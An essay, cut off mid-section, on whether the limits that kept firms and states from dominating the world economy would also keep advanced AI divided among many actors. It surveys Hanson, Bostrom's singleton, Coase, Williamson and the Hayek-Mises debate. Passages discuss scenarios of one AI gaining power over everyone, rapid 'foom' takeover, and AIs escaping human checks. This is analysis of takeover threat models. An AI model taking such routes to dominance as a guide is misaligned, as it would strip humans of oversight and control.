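# Why no firm or nation has dominated the world economy, and whether the same limits would hold for AI

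## The argument from firms and nations

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how many independent actors a world with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would contain. Some expect one AI, or one group controlling it, to gain power over everyone else. Others expect many companies and governments to run their own AI systems and compete with one another, much as they compete today. Those who expect many actors often argue from history. No company has taken over the world economy despite centuries of growth, and no state has conquered the world despite millennia of war. If specific causes prevented this, and would also act on organizations of AIs, then power over AI should stay divided too.

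The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) that people who fear a takeover by a few powerful AIs are repeating an old mistake about firms. In his summary, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected capitalism to produce a monopoly in each industry, and the monopolies to merge into a few firms that would run the whole economy badly. He likens this to the common belief that wars must eventually leave a single empire. Hanson says most scholars today do not expect firms to become huge, even without regulation.

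Hanson's post responded to a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who pictured advanced AI as a large collection of separate services, such as interpreting requests, testing software or monitoring other systems, often supplied by different firms. Each service would have a narrow job and so little reason to take over the world. Hanson quotes several critics who thought a unified system would win. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that in deep learning, a system trained on a whole task from end to end has tended to beat one that engineers assemble from designed parts. Another critic argued that many complex tasks do not split cleanly, and that services which need similar abilities would be more efficient to merge. Hanson thinks both sides are arguing about the size of the "lumps", meaning sets of tasks that one system does so much more efficiently together that dividing them would be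 wasteful. Economists have long studied the same question about firms, under the name "make or buy", and Hanson takes from them that small is usually more efficient unless there is a specific reason to be big.

He describes the state of scholarly opinion here but gives no figures on firm size. He also grants that several features of current policy push technology firms to grow, including patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulation, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them. If policy can raise the size at which firms stop growing, AI companies will not necessarily face the same limit. He answers Shah that even today's machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure and that larger ones will need more. That may well be true, but internal structure does not imply separate control, since a large company can have hundreds of departments under one board.

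Two years earlier Hanson had made a wider comparison, between AIs and organizations in general. He argued that firms, cities and nations are already much more powerful than most individuals, and in a sense smarter, yet they mostly stay under control and small ones survive beside large ones. Outsiders control organizations mostly through external pressure, so they rarely need to know what goes on inside. Courts can punish an organization, its owners and its managers for breaking the law. Customers and partners who feel cheated can deal with it less. People who lost nothing may still shun an offender and earn credit with their associates for doing so, and political coalitions can exclude it and turn governments against it. Hanson saw no clear reason why law, competition, social norms and politics should stop working once organizations have AIs inside them. He admitted that they sometimes fail,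 as wars, revolutions and thefts show. He also said they might fail altogether in a "foom", in which one initially small AI project quickly outgrows the rest of the world combined, though he thinks this unlikely.

The comparison suits firms better than states. Competition restrains both, but firms also have a stronger authority above them. A firm that breaks the law faces a government with police and courts, whereas a government that invades its neighbour faces only other governments. An AI company in a well-run country is in the same position as any other firm. If it grew able to defy that country's government, it would be in the position of a state, and the law would stop restraining it just when the other checks were most needed.

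### One firm, one state or one AI

Writers on this subject often treat three different predictions as one: that a single firm will own the economy, that a single state will rule the world, and that a single AI system will control everything. Any of these could come true without the others. One company might supply all the world's AI and still pay taxes and obey the courts. One state might rule the world while thousands of AI companies compete inside it. Every company might use the same AI system while remaining separately owned. Whether that last world has one actor or thousands depends on whether the copies of the system pursue a common aim of their own or the aims of their various owners. An actor is independent if it has its own aims and can act on them without another's permission, so the number of independent actors can differ greatly from the number of companies, AI designs or running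 copies.

The historical evidence is more relevant to some of the three predictions than to others. The history of firms is evidence about who will own the economy, and the history of states is evidence about who will rule. Neither includes an AI system of the relevant kind, so any lesson about such a system has to be drawn by analogy.

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), supplied the standard term for the most concentrated outcome. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The term covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. It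 also covers a world whose advanced cultures have all come to accept the same values, and one in which everyone follows a single self-enforcing moral code that produces coordinated action. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

A singleton in this sense may contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, just as a liberal democracy does. The survival of many competing firms is therefore no evidence against a singleton, since a world republic could have millions of firms and still have one agency that set the terms for them all. So Hanson's argument has to rest on the record of states as well as firms.

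In a multipolar outcome, several AIs, or several actors equipped with AI, hold comparable power. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, describes a similar condition in which AI systems have different goals, each has only partial power over the world, and none can destroy or control the others. Wu requires this condition to last for a significant time but not forever, which seems right, since no arrangement of power is guaranteed to last. With four or five AIs, each would have to plan around the others' likely moves, much as great powers do, whereas with billions, no single AI would count for much and the situation would look more like a market.

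Dominating can mean controlling more resources than all rivals combined, or being able to defeat them all. A state with 60% of the world's output might still be unable to disarm a small rival that has nuclear weapons, while a small group with a weapon that nobody could counter might defeat everyone despite owning very little. A singleton need not own most of the world's wealth, but it must be able to defeat its rivals, or at least stop them from ever becoming a threat.

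Having many AIs rather than one would not by itself make humans safe. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, grants for the sake of argument that distinct AIs might enforce property rights among themselves, but points out that humans have such a system too and never extended it to the dodo. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises a related worry, that AIs might check one another effectively and still act towards humans as a government that nobody checks.

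### Who expects what

In 2005, Bostrom thought that life originating on Earth would more likely than not eventually form a singleton. His main evidence is also historical. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and now there are regional alliances and international bodies as well. He says that this trend, if extended, points to a single agency. Hanson argues from the fact that the trend has never reached that point. The historical record alone makes it hard to choose between these readings, because a process on its way to one unit and a process that stops short of one would look much alike partway through. Choosing would require knowing what has made political units grow, what has held them back, and whether technology is changing the balance. Bostrom thinks that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might help a singleton to form,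 while cryptography might make some kinds harder to establish, particularly those that rely on strong central control.

Critics often group the economist Tyler Cowen with Hanson, but Cowen's views only partly fit the argument. In a January 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that AI agents would "replicate markets on their own", with their own currencies and a system of property rights. He expected this to vindicate the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among the people in an economy. He also said that the choice of a decentralized world was made long before humans existed and that nobody can now reverse it. These claims resemble Hanson's view.

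Cowen disagrees with this argument about what a firm is. In a 1937 article, the economist Ronald Coase contrasted the planning inside a firm with the market outside. Cowen thinks this contrast is wrong. He sees the firm as part of the market, always making contracts in it and subject to its checks, and he sees Amazon's success as an example of the market working. Someone who holds this view cannot easily cite the limits of large firms as limits of central control. Cowen also disagrees about states. He told Patel that the strategy that has worked best so far is for relatively benevolent nations to become hegemons (states strong enough to set the rules for others), and that he wants the United States, the United Kingdom and some other nations to establish dominance in AI. He conceded that this may not work forever, and that leading in AI could make the American government worse. He hopes for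 a world in which a great many AI agents trade with one another and a small bloc of states is dominant.

Much of the support for a world of many AIs expresses a preference rather than a forecast. People who favour broad access to AI argue that plural societies have been more resilient than concentrated ones and have done more for their members' freedom and welfare, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants one trusted AI in charge. Even if they are right, a singleton could still be coming. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026), for example, credits the survival of the United States over 250 years to checks and balances, since its presidents were not all saints or geniuses, and calls for people to build a similar division of power into the way they make and deploy AI. It warns that if they fail to, they may be unable to reach a decentralized future by centralized means, just as bloody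 revolutions often end in authoritarian regimes. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's position, because if the existing limits were going to keep AI plural anyway, the need to build plurality in would be much less urgent.

### The argument in steps

Hanson does not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. No firm has come to own the world economy and no state has come to rule the world, although many people expected one or the other.
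2. Specific limits on the growth of organizations explain this.
3. Organizations of AIs will face the same limits, at something like the same strength.
4. So AI will remain divided among many independent actors, none of which dominates in either sense.

Hardly anyone disputes the historical record, but the claim that specific limits explain it is more open to doubt. Distance, slow communications or bad luck might account for some of the failures, and large firms have existed for only a few centuries. The argument depends most on the claim that the limits carry over to AI. No land animal has ever weighed a thousand tonnes, because as an animal gets bigger, its weight rises faster than the strength of its legs. That record is good evidence about future land animals but not about ships, which have no legs. Similarly, the history of firms and states supports a forecast about AI only to the extent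 that the causes that limited them would also be present in organizations of AIs.

Hanson has a reason to expect the same limits to hold for AI. The essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* summarizes his view that people will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into jobs and social roles made for humans, and that the legal and social incentives that constrain humans will then constrain AIs. This is a guess about what developers will find it profitable to build. A company might well keep its existing troubles if it filled its posts with different AIs from different suppliers, but it might not if it filled every post with copies of one AI, because the copies may lack the conflicting interests that cause much of the trouble among human staff.

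Several limits have kept firms and nations from dominating the world economy, and whether each would hold for AI is a separate question. Some arise inside an organization. As it grows, getting its members to act together becomes harder, because information gets lost between layers and members work toward different goals. Economists call this burden coordination costs. An organization also has an agency problem whenever someone acting on its behalf has other aims and nobody can fully observe what that person does. And its leaders cannot collect everything its members know, especially tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down or pass on. Other limits arise between organizations. Trade often gets a strong party what it wants more cheaply than conquest would. Weaker states arm or ally against the strongest one, which international relations scholars call balancing. Rivals copy innovations,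 which tends to shrink the leader's advantage.

These limits could fail separately. An organization of AIs that never quarrelled and lost no information might escape every internal limit and still face a coalition of rivals too strong for it to beat. Another might be as inefficient as a government ministry and still win because its long technical lead gave rivals no time to combine or copy it. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds if even one limit still binds every AI actor, and an opponent must show that at least one actor could escape them all. If AIs had no agency problem, for example, one of the main reasons human firms stop growing would disappear, but other states would resist just as strongly.

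## Why firms stop growing

Economists usually trace their thinking on this question to *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937), which asked why planning inside firms exists alongside markets. Economists at the time described an economy steered entirely by prices, yet a worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because a manager told him to. Coase explained firms by the cost of using a market, where a buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase. Economists now call the costs of doing this transaction costs. An employer avoids most of them with a single contract, under which the employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This suits work whose details the employer cannot foresee, because she can decide later what she wants done.

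If firms save these costs, Coase asked, "why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" The American economist Frank Knight had already argued that competition can survive only if firms become less efficient as they grow, because the chance to charge monopoly prices always gives a firm a reason to absorb its competitors. He doubted that general principles could explain where a firm's growth stops, and thought it depended largely on personality and historical accident.

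Coase suggested three reasons why a growing firm's costs might rise. Each additional transaction may cost more to organize than the last. The person in charge may make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. And the firm may have to pay more for what it uses, for instance because some people prefer small firms and want extra pay to join a large one. He expected organizing costs and mistakes to increase when a firm's activities are far apart or unlike one another, and when prices change often. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize it. In practice, a firm takes on many transactions at a time. A carmaker that wants to stop buying tyres has to take over everything the tyre maker does, or it will have to buy rubber instead.

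Coase saw that many firms can exist only if the costs of organizing rise with a firm's size. If markets were merely cheaper for some things, one firm could still do all the work that firms do best and buy the rest. He also saw that new technology can make firms larger or smaller. The telephone and telegraph made it cheaper to run a distant branch, which should make firms larger, but he added in a footnote that most inventions also make markets cheaper to use, so the result depends on which cost falls more. AI could also have either effect. Cheaper management would favour bigger firms, but AIs that could find suppliers and write contracts at almost no cost would favour smaller ones.

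None of this established how fast internal costs rise, or whether they have to rise at all. Later economists tried to find out by studying what goes wrong inside firms.

### Losses between layers

A manager can oversee only so many people, so a growing firm has to add layers of managers between the top and the shop floor. These layers reduce how many pairs of people need to talk to each other. Among 100 people there are 4,950 pairs who might need to talk, while a hierarchy of 100 people has only 99 links between a subordinate and a boss. But news and instructions then have to pass through one or more managers before they reach the people who need them.

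The economist Oliver Williamson built a model on this in 1967. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his reasoning at length. Williamson drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites, yet the tellers believed they had left out nothing important. When eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from an owl, the last drawing was a recognizable cat.

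Williamson used α for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If α is the same at every level, the bottom layer of an organization with n layers carries out α^(n−1) of what the top intends, because there are n − 1 steps between them. If each subordinate carries out 90% of what his own boss intends, the bottom layer of a seven-layer firm carries out 0.9^6, or about 53%, of what the head of the firm intends, and nearly half of its work goes into something else.

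Conflicting aims make this loss of control worse, but Williamson said it would exist even if subordinates shared their superiors' aims perfectly, because messages would still degrade. The head of an expanding firm also has to give up detail to take in information about the new parts, because her attention was already full. In his model, shared aims would prevent the loss only if messages also arrived intact and leaders could absorb them.

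To find the best number of layers, Williamson weighed this loss against the gain from having more workers. Suppose each manager oversees s people, so that the bottom layer has s^(n−1) production workers. Let P be the value of what one of them would produce if nothing were lost, let w be that worker's wage, and suppose each layer earns β times as much as the layer below. The firm's output is then worth P(αs)^(n−1), and its profit is that sum minus everyone's wages. The number of layers that gives the highest profit, as Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of the field, writes it, is

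n* = 1 + (1 / log α) × [log(w/P) + log(s/(s − β)) + log(log s / log(αs))]

Since α is less than 1, log α is negative, so the bracket must also be negative for the firm to have more than one layer. The bracket is negative when wages are low compared with what workers produce. As α approaches 1, log α approaches zero and the best number of layers grows without limit.

Suppose each manager oversees ten people and earns one and a half times as much as each of them, and a production worker's wage is 43% of P. With α at 0.8, the formula gives a best firm of between three and four layers and roughly 400 production workers. With α at 0.9, the best firm has seven layers and about a million production workers. With α at 0.95, it has almost fourteen layers and about seven trillion workers, several hundred times the number of people alive.

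No firm would get that far, because it would run out of customers or workers first. Williamson assumed that the price of the product and the wage stay the same however large the firm becomes. But the model is still very sensitive to α, which measures how faithfully people carry out instructions. Each extra layer multiplies the workforce by ten, so a modest improvement in α allows an enormous increase in size. This makes the model hard to test, because predicting a firm's size requires knowing α very precisely, and Williamson took α as given. Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain the source of the loss.

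Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn tried to go further and show that every organization must eventually become uncontrollable. They simulated a brilliant boss and a completely honest, obedient worker who exchange slightly garbled messages. The boss needs information to know what to ask for, so a poor answer leads to a poor question, which leads to a worse answer. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, and in the other two when they ran the simulation for longer. Their first version did not collapse, and they got this result after changing an assumption so that the quality of the worker's answers fell more than in proportion to the quality of the boss's questions. They based the change on experiments showing that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them, but they admit that a simulation of this kind proves nothing. It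 is weak evidence that all organizations fail, though it illustrates how control could break down without anyone shirking or lying.

### Getting people to do the work

People also shirk and lie, and much of the later theory is about the cost of stopping them. Suppose n people work together and split the proceeds equally. Each unit of effort adds one unit to the team's output, and effort a costs the person who makes it a²/2, so each further bit of effort is harder than the last. The team does best if everyone works until the next bit of effort costs as much as it produces, at a = 1. But each member receives only 1/n of what he adds, so he stops at a = 1/n. Two partners each put in half the efficient effort and achieve 75% of the possible gain (output minus the cost of effort). Ten partners each put in a tenth and achieve 19%, and a hundred achieve about 2%.

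*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that no sharing rule, equal or not, gets every member to put in the efficient level of effort if nobody can see individual effort and the team always shares out its whole output. Border (2004) explains why in lecture notes of the same title. Suppose output comes in slightly below the target. Nobody knows who slacked, so to deter everyone the rule must cut each member's pay by at least what that member would have gained by slacking. In a team of n people at the efficient level of effort, these cuts must add up to about n times the shortfall in output. But a team that always shares out exactly what it produces can cut total pay only by the shortfall.

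A team can solve this problem if it can throw money away or give it to an outsider. Each member gets a fixed bonus if the team reaches the efficient output and nothing if it falls short, and the outsider keeps whatever is left. If the bonus is worth more to each member than the effort required, each is better off doing his part when the others do theirs. Holmstrom concluded that firms in which ownership is partly separate from labour have an advantage over partnerships. His result explains why large partnerships are inefficient, but it does not by itself imply a limit on firms with an outside owner. The remedy also gives the owner a reason to hope that the team falls just short of the target, because he then keeps everything.

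Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed a different remedy in 1972. Their example was two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck, where no one can tell from the loaded truck how hard either man lifted. The men gain by having someone watch them, and the watcher will do the job properly if she keeps whatever is left after paying the others. On this view, the owner of a firm is its monitor. The arrangement works well in a workshop, but an owner cannot watch ten thousand people. Once she hires managers to do it, or sells shares to raise money, the people doing the watching no longer keep what is left.

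In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed the cost of separating a firm's ownership from its management. A manager who owns the whole firm and spends $1 million of its money on a private jet pays the full million himself. If he owns 10% of the shares, the jet costs him $100,000. Investors expect such spending, so they pay less for the shares or spend money on audits, and managers accept restrictions to reassure them. Jensen and Meckling called the cost of the audits and restrictions, plus whatever loss remains, agency costs. A firm that needs other people's money to grow has to bear these costs.

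Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz found in 1978 that a growing hierarchy need not eventually become too expensive to supervise. Mookherjee outlines their argument. An owner who watches all her workers herself cannot hire many, because the more she has, the less often she checks each one, and the less they work. But she can hire supervisors and check them as often as she used to check workers, while each supervisor checks as many workers as she did. The supervisors then face the same incentives the workers faced before, and work equally hard for the same pay. As long as the original small firm earned more than she could have earned by working alone, her profit grows without limit as she adds more layers in the same way.

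Supervision limits a firm's size if workers know exactly when someone is watching. They then work only at those times, so every hour of work needs an hour of supervision, every hour of supervision must itself be supervised, and the owner runs out of hours in the week. Random checks remove this limit because workers can't tell when they will be watched.

Economists still disagree about how much the finding proves. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that it rests on "brave additional assumptions" and that a later paper refuted it mathematically. Mookherjee accepts it and reports that it still holds after several changes meant to make the model more realistic. In 1994, Yingyi Qian changed the model so that output depends directly on the effort of every manager above a worker. Mookherjee reads Qian's paper as showing that losses then multiply from layer to layer and the firm stops growing,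 provided nobody can be made to work at full effort. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, read the same paper as showing that loss of control does not limit growth, perhaps because Qian also considered a case in which it does not. In their own model, growth is limited for some parameter values but not others, and they think both sets of values are reasonable.

Mookherjee objects that Qian never explained why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on subordinates. One answer is Coase's 1937 point that managers also decide what to make and where to put people, and a bad decision wastes the work of everyone below, however hard they try.

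Workers can also bribe supervisors to hide slacking, as Jean Tirole pointed out in 1986, and the owner then has to pay supervisors a reward for reporting honestly. Mookherjee describes one model in which such collusion limits firm size because larger firms are less likely to catch it. In another, supervisors with overlapping duties check each other and the limit disappears. He concludes that economists still lack a workable model in which supervision and collusion produce a definite firm size.

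So theorists have had trouble showing that conflicting aims alone stop firms from growing. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, still includes them among three reasons why human organizations run into decreasing returns: people have limited attention and memory, they lose much of what they know when they hand work over, and their private career concerns divide them as the group grows. If Calvo and Wellisz were right, limited attention and lost information limit growth more than the usual stories about lazy employees suggest.

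### Why a merged firm cannot leave its parts alone

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Williamson asked why firms cannot keep growing through what he called selective intervention. The idea gives a simpler argument for one giant firm, which needs no theory of supervision. Suppose a firm buys its supplier, lets the supplier's manager carry on as before and keep his profits, and promises to step in only when doing so would make the two businesses better off together. The merged firm would do as well as the two separate firms when head office did nothing, and better when it stepped in. Every merger would then pay, and enough of them would leave one firm running everything.

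His answer was that head office cannot make the promise binding. Before the merger, the supplier owned his machines and kept what the business earned. Afterwards, head office owns the machines, sets the internal price for what he delivers, and decides how much of the shared overheads to charge to his division. It can shift his profits elsewhere by changing the accounts, and courts generally refuse to hear a dispute between two divisions of one company, although they would hear it between two companies. The supplier, now a division manager, expects this and has less reason to try.

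When a firm buys a business and keeps the former owner on as manager, paying him large performance bonuses can encourage him to misuse machines he no longer owns. He can run them hard, skip the maintenance, collect his bonus and leave head office to pay for repairs. Head office therefore tends to put him on a salary and supervise him more closely, which weakens his effort. Williamson also thought that head offices intervene too often, partly because managers like managing and partly because divisions lobby for favours.

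Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart gave a different answer in 1986, one that applies even when head office is honest and does not meddle. No contract covers everything that might happen, and they defined ownership of an asset as the right to decide on all the uses that the contract leaves open. Buying a firm transfers that right from the seller to the buyer.

A merger strengthens the buyer's reasons to invest but weakens the seller's, so it is worthwhile only when the buyer's investments matter more. Suppose a toolmaker can spend $40 on improving a part, the improvement is worth $100 to his customer, and nobody could have described it in a contract beforehand. If he owns his workshop, the customer needs his consent to use the improvement. They bargain and split the $100 evenly, so he gains $10 and makes the investment. If the customer owns the workshop, she can use the improvement without his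 consent. He expects little or nothing for it, so he does not invest, and together they lose a gain of $60. If the important investment were the customer's instead, she should own the workshop. One owner of everything would leave everyone else with weak reasons to invest in anything a contract could not describe.

Williamson attributed the drawbacks of merging to how head office behaves afterward, while Grossman and Hart attributed them to what people do beforehand because they know who will be in control. Both explanations assume that the manager of the acquired business has interests of his own. If he cared only about the joint result, he would maintain the machines and make the improvement whoever owned the workshop, and selective intervention would work.

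### How large firms have become

Walmart, the world's largest private employer, has about 2.1 million employees, or roughly one in 1,700 of the world's 3.6 billion workers. It looks larger by revenue, which was $681 billion in the year to January 2025, equal to 0.6% of world output. The World Bank put world output at about $111 trillion for 2024. But world output counts only the value each firm adds to what it buys, and Walmart spent most of its revenue on the goods it sold. After paying for them, it had about $169 billion left, or 0.15% of world output, and part of that went to other firms for things like electricity and advertising.

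Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned roughly $300 billion before tax in 2022, when oil was expensive. That was about 0.3% of world output, and most of it reflects the value of the oil more than any special skill in organizing people. The East India Company ruled large parts of India, but it used an army to do so. No firm that grew by producing and selling has come close to controlling more than all its rivals combined.

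Firms do not gather around a best size for their industry. If they did, these figures would be easy to explain. Robert Axtell, using US census data for 1997 on firms with at least one employee, reported in *Science* in 2001 that the share of firms with at least s employees is roughly proportional to 1/s^1.06, so for every tenfold increase in size there are about eleven times fewer firms. The pattern holds from tiny firms to the very largest, with no bunching in the middle. Statisticians get the same pattern from a simple process in which a firm's percentage growth is random and does not depend on its size. If large firms ran into steeply rising costs, one would expect their growth to slow noticeably.

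Firms may face limits on size even though their sizes vary widely. Robert Lucas suggested in 1978 that managers differ in talent and that the best firm size is larger for more talented managers, so the range of firm sizes may just reflect the range of ability. Alternatively, costs may hardly vary with size over most of the range. According to a passage quoted in *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (Pollock, 2005), a good deal of evidence suggests that firms of very different sizes are about equally efficient, and American manufacturing is considerably more concentrated than economies of scale require. Where costs vary that little, luck and market power can determine which firms grow. The economist George Stigler, quoted in Canback's *Limits of Firm Size*, remarked that if being large were a great advantage, small companies would soon disappear. They have not, so the advantages of size,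 like the disadvantages, are probably modest.

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit on firm size comes from Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, who collected about a hundred years of tax records on American corporations. The largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% by 2018. The share of the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Concentration rose mostly in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale trade afterwards. It rose most in the industries that invested most heavily in research and information technology, where output also grew faster. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann take this as a sign that economies of scale have been getting stronger. The faster output growth makes it less likely that the big firms simply raised prices and restricted supply, but does not rule it out.

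This weakens the idea that firms meet a natural limit at some particular size. It fits Coase's account, in which firms stop growing when organizing work internally starts to cost more than buying it on the market, so the limit moves whenever either cost changes. Computers, telephones and better accounting have apparently lowered the cost of running a large firm more than they have lowered the cost of using the market.

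Concentration among the largest 1% of corporations is weak evidence that firms could grow without limit. The United States has millions of corporations, so the largest 1% includes tens of thousands of firms, many of which compete with one another. The very largest have not grown relative to the economy, at least by number of employees. AT&T employed about a million Americans in the early 1980s, around 1% of everyone at work, before the government broke it up under the antitrust laws. Walmart now employs about 1.6 million, also around 1%. Governments have blocked mergers and split up companies throughout the period, so that ceiling is partly political, though nobody knows how much.

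The long rise in concentration mainly challenges Hanson's claim that organizations of AIs would face the old limits at roughly their old strength. The limits on firms loosened considerably within a single century, while every firm still had human managers. There is no record of a firm in which the cost of adding people stopped rising altogether, so history offers little guidance on how far such a firm would grow.

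## Knowledge that no single planner can hold

A company with honest, hard-working staff would still have to decide what they should do. Between the world wars, when many people hoped that governments would take over industry, economists argued about whether a state that owned every factory could work out how best to use them. This became known as the socialist calculation debate, but a private firm or an AI that owned every factory would face the same problem.

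### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people under socialism could swap consumer goods, such as cigars for cigarettes, so those goods could have prices. But the community would own all the machines, mines and steel, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices. A new railway, for example, would reduce the resources needed to move some goods, but building it would use up labour, iron and coal. Planners could list these quantities, but they would have no common unit for comparing what the railway would save with what it would use up. In a market economy, the price of iron reflects what other users would pay for it, so a railway company can compare savings and costs in money.

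The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. In his scheme, as Klein (1996) describes it in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, a central board sets a price for every good, and the managers of state enterprises produce each good until one more unit would cost as much as its price. The board then raises the prices of goods in shortage and lowers the prices of goods in surplus. By the 1960s Lange thought computers had made this trial and error unnecessary, because planners could enter the equations for the whole economy and "obtain the solution in less than a second". Klein points out that Lange had chaired Poland's economic council in the 1950s and never tried to put his scheme into practice.

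Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had already argued that no planner would have the right numbers to put into the equations, which was a bigger difficulty than solving them. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is about what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place." A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Planners have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. He also thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so a plan based on last month's reports would always be out of date.

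Prices deal with this by passing on very little information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it. They do not need to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal. Makers of substitutes see more demand and raise their own prices, and the adjustment spreads to people who never learn the original cause.

Hayek's examples are mostly facts that somebody could report, such as a ship's empty hold, and modern sensors and networks can send such facts to a head office almost at once. Tacit knowledge is harder to send because the people who have it may not be able to explain it, as when a good baker can't say how she knows the dough is ready. Other knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something, such as whether customers will buy a new product. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) describes how the economists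 Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela use this point against Lange. They think he was wrong to treat planning as a computing problem, because they see the market as a way to discover information as well as use it.

Computing speed is no longer the obstacle to economic planning that it once was. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko used to joke that, with the help of computers, a fully checked plan for the following year would be ready in 30,000 years. Today's fastest computers are roughly a billion times faster than those of the mid-1980s, which would cut that time to about 15 minutes, but they would still need the right data.

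Hayek conceded that a single mind with all the relevant facts could conceivably reach the same result as the market, which matters a great deal for AI. That mind would have to assign every resource a number for its value relative to its alternatives, and use these numbers much as traders use prices. So a planner who knew enough could calculate prices without any trade, and Mises's objection would hold only as long as Hayek's did. Mises's followers reject this and say that calculation has nothing to do with solving equations. But Mises himself thought that an unchanging economy could do without calculation, which suggests that the planners' problem is not knowing what has changed.

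Whether any planner could know enough remains open. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, says that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle, but still argues that government planners could not use any AI to replace the market. *The Political Economy of Complexity* (2022) goes further, arguing that socialist planning involves a problem no computer can solve. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares central and divided planning by computer, but it does not settle the question because it does not yet include a common discovery problem, and Hayek's followers think markets have their biggest advantage in discovery.

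### A firm without outside prices

In 1962 the economist Murray Rothbard applied Mises's argument to private firms, in a book now published as *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*. Large firms often make something in one division and use it in another. To judge how well each division is doing, head office needs a price for what one supplies to the other, and it can take that price from the outside market.

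In Rothbard's example, a company spends 100 ounces of gold on materials and takes a year to turn them into a part. It then spends 15 ounces on labour and land, takes another year to turn the part into a product, and sells the product for 140. The company as a whole makes a good profit. But if other firms sell the same part for 103 ounces, the division that makes the part has turned 100 into 103, a return of 3% when the going rate of interest is 5%. The division that makes the product has turned 118 into 140, a return of about 19% (the book's 29% is an arithmetical slip). The company should probably close the first division and buy the part. If nobody else made the part, the company would know only that 115 ounces had become 140 over the two years, and it could not tell which division had earned the money.

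Rothbard concluded that no firm on a free market could take over the whole production of any capital good, let alone the whole economy. In a later chapter of *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he predicts that if all firms merged into one cartel, the cartel would make heavy losses and quickly break up.

Firms sometimes work without outside prices. They charge one division for another's output at cost plus a margin, or they let the divisions bargain. Rothbard called such prices arbitrary symbols, while Klein makes the weaker claim that they contain less information than market prices. The weaker claim seems to me only partly supported by the evidence, because Klein also observes that innovative firms tend to use parts nobody else makes, and many innovative firms survive. He reports that economists had done little empirical work on the question.

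Even in its strong form, Rothbard's limit would stop a firm from owning the whole economy but not from dominating it, in the sense of controlling more than all its rivals combined. Klein notes that one other producer is enough to create an outside market. A firm that made 95% of everything would therefore still have prices to consult, although its own decisions would largely set them.

The limit also does little to stop states. Rothbard thought fear of losses would keep private owners from building one big firm, but that a government could take over all industry by force and accept the waste. A world government could also leave factories in private hands and tax them, which would require very little of a planner's knowledge.

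### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, build on Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership to ask how AI would change the balance between central and local control. In one of their examples, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, and either the managers own their cafés or headquarters owns both. Everyone can make an effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what her neighbours like to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds.

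The coordination gain, λ, is the value of a person's extra effort when headquarters directs both cafés, divided by its value when headquarters directs only one. If λ is 1, running them together adds nothing. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction (between 0 and 1) of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could still produce by running her café without headquarters.

Each person's share depends on what she adds to the group, averaged over all the orders in which the three could join. In half of these orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what her own café earns alone, because in the model the two managers cannot team up without headquarters. In a sixth of the orders she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining third she joins last and completes the chain.

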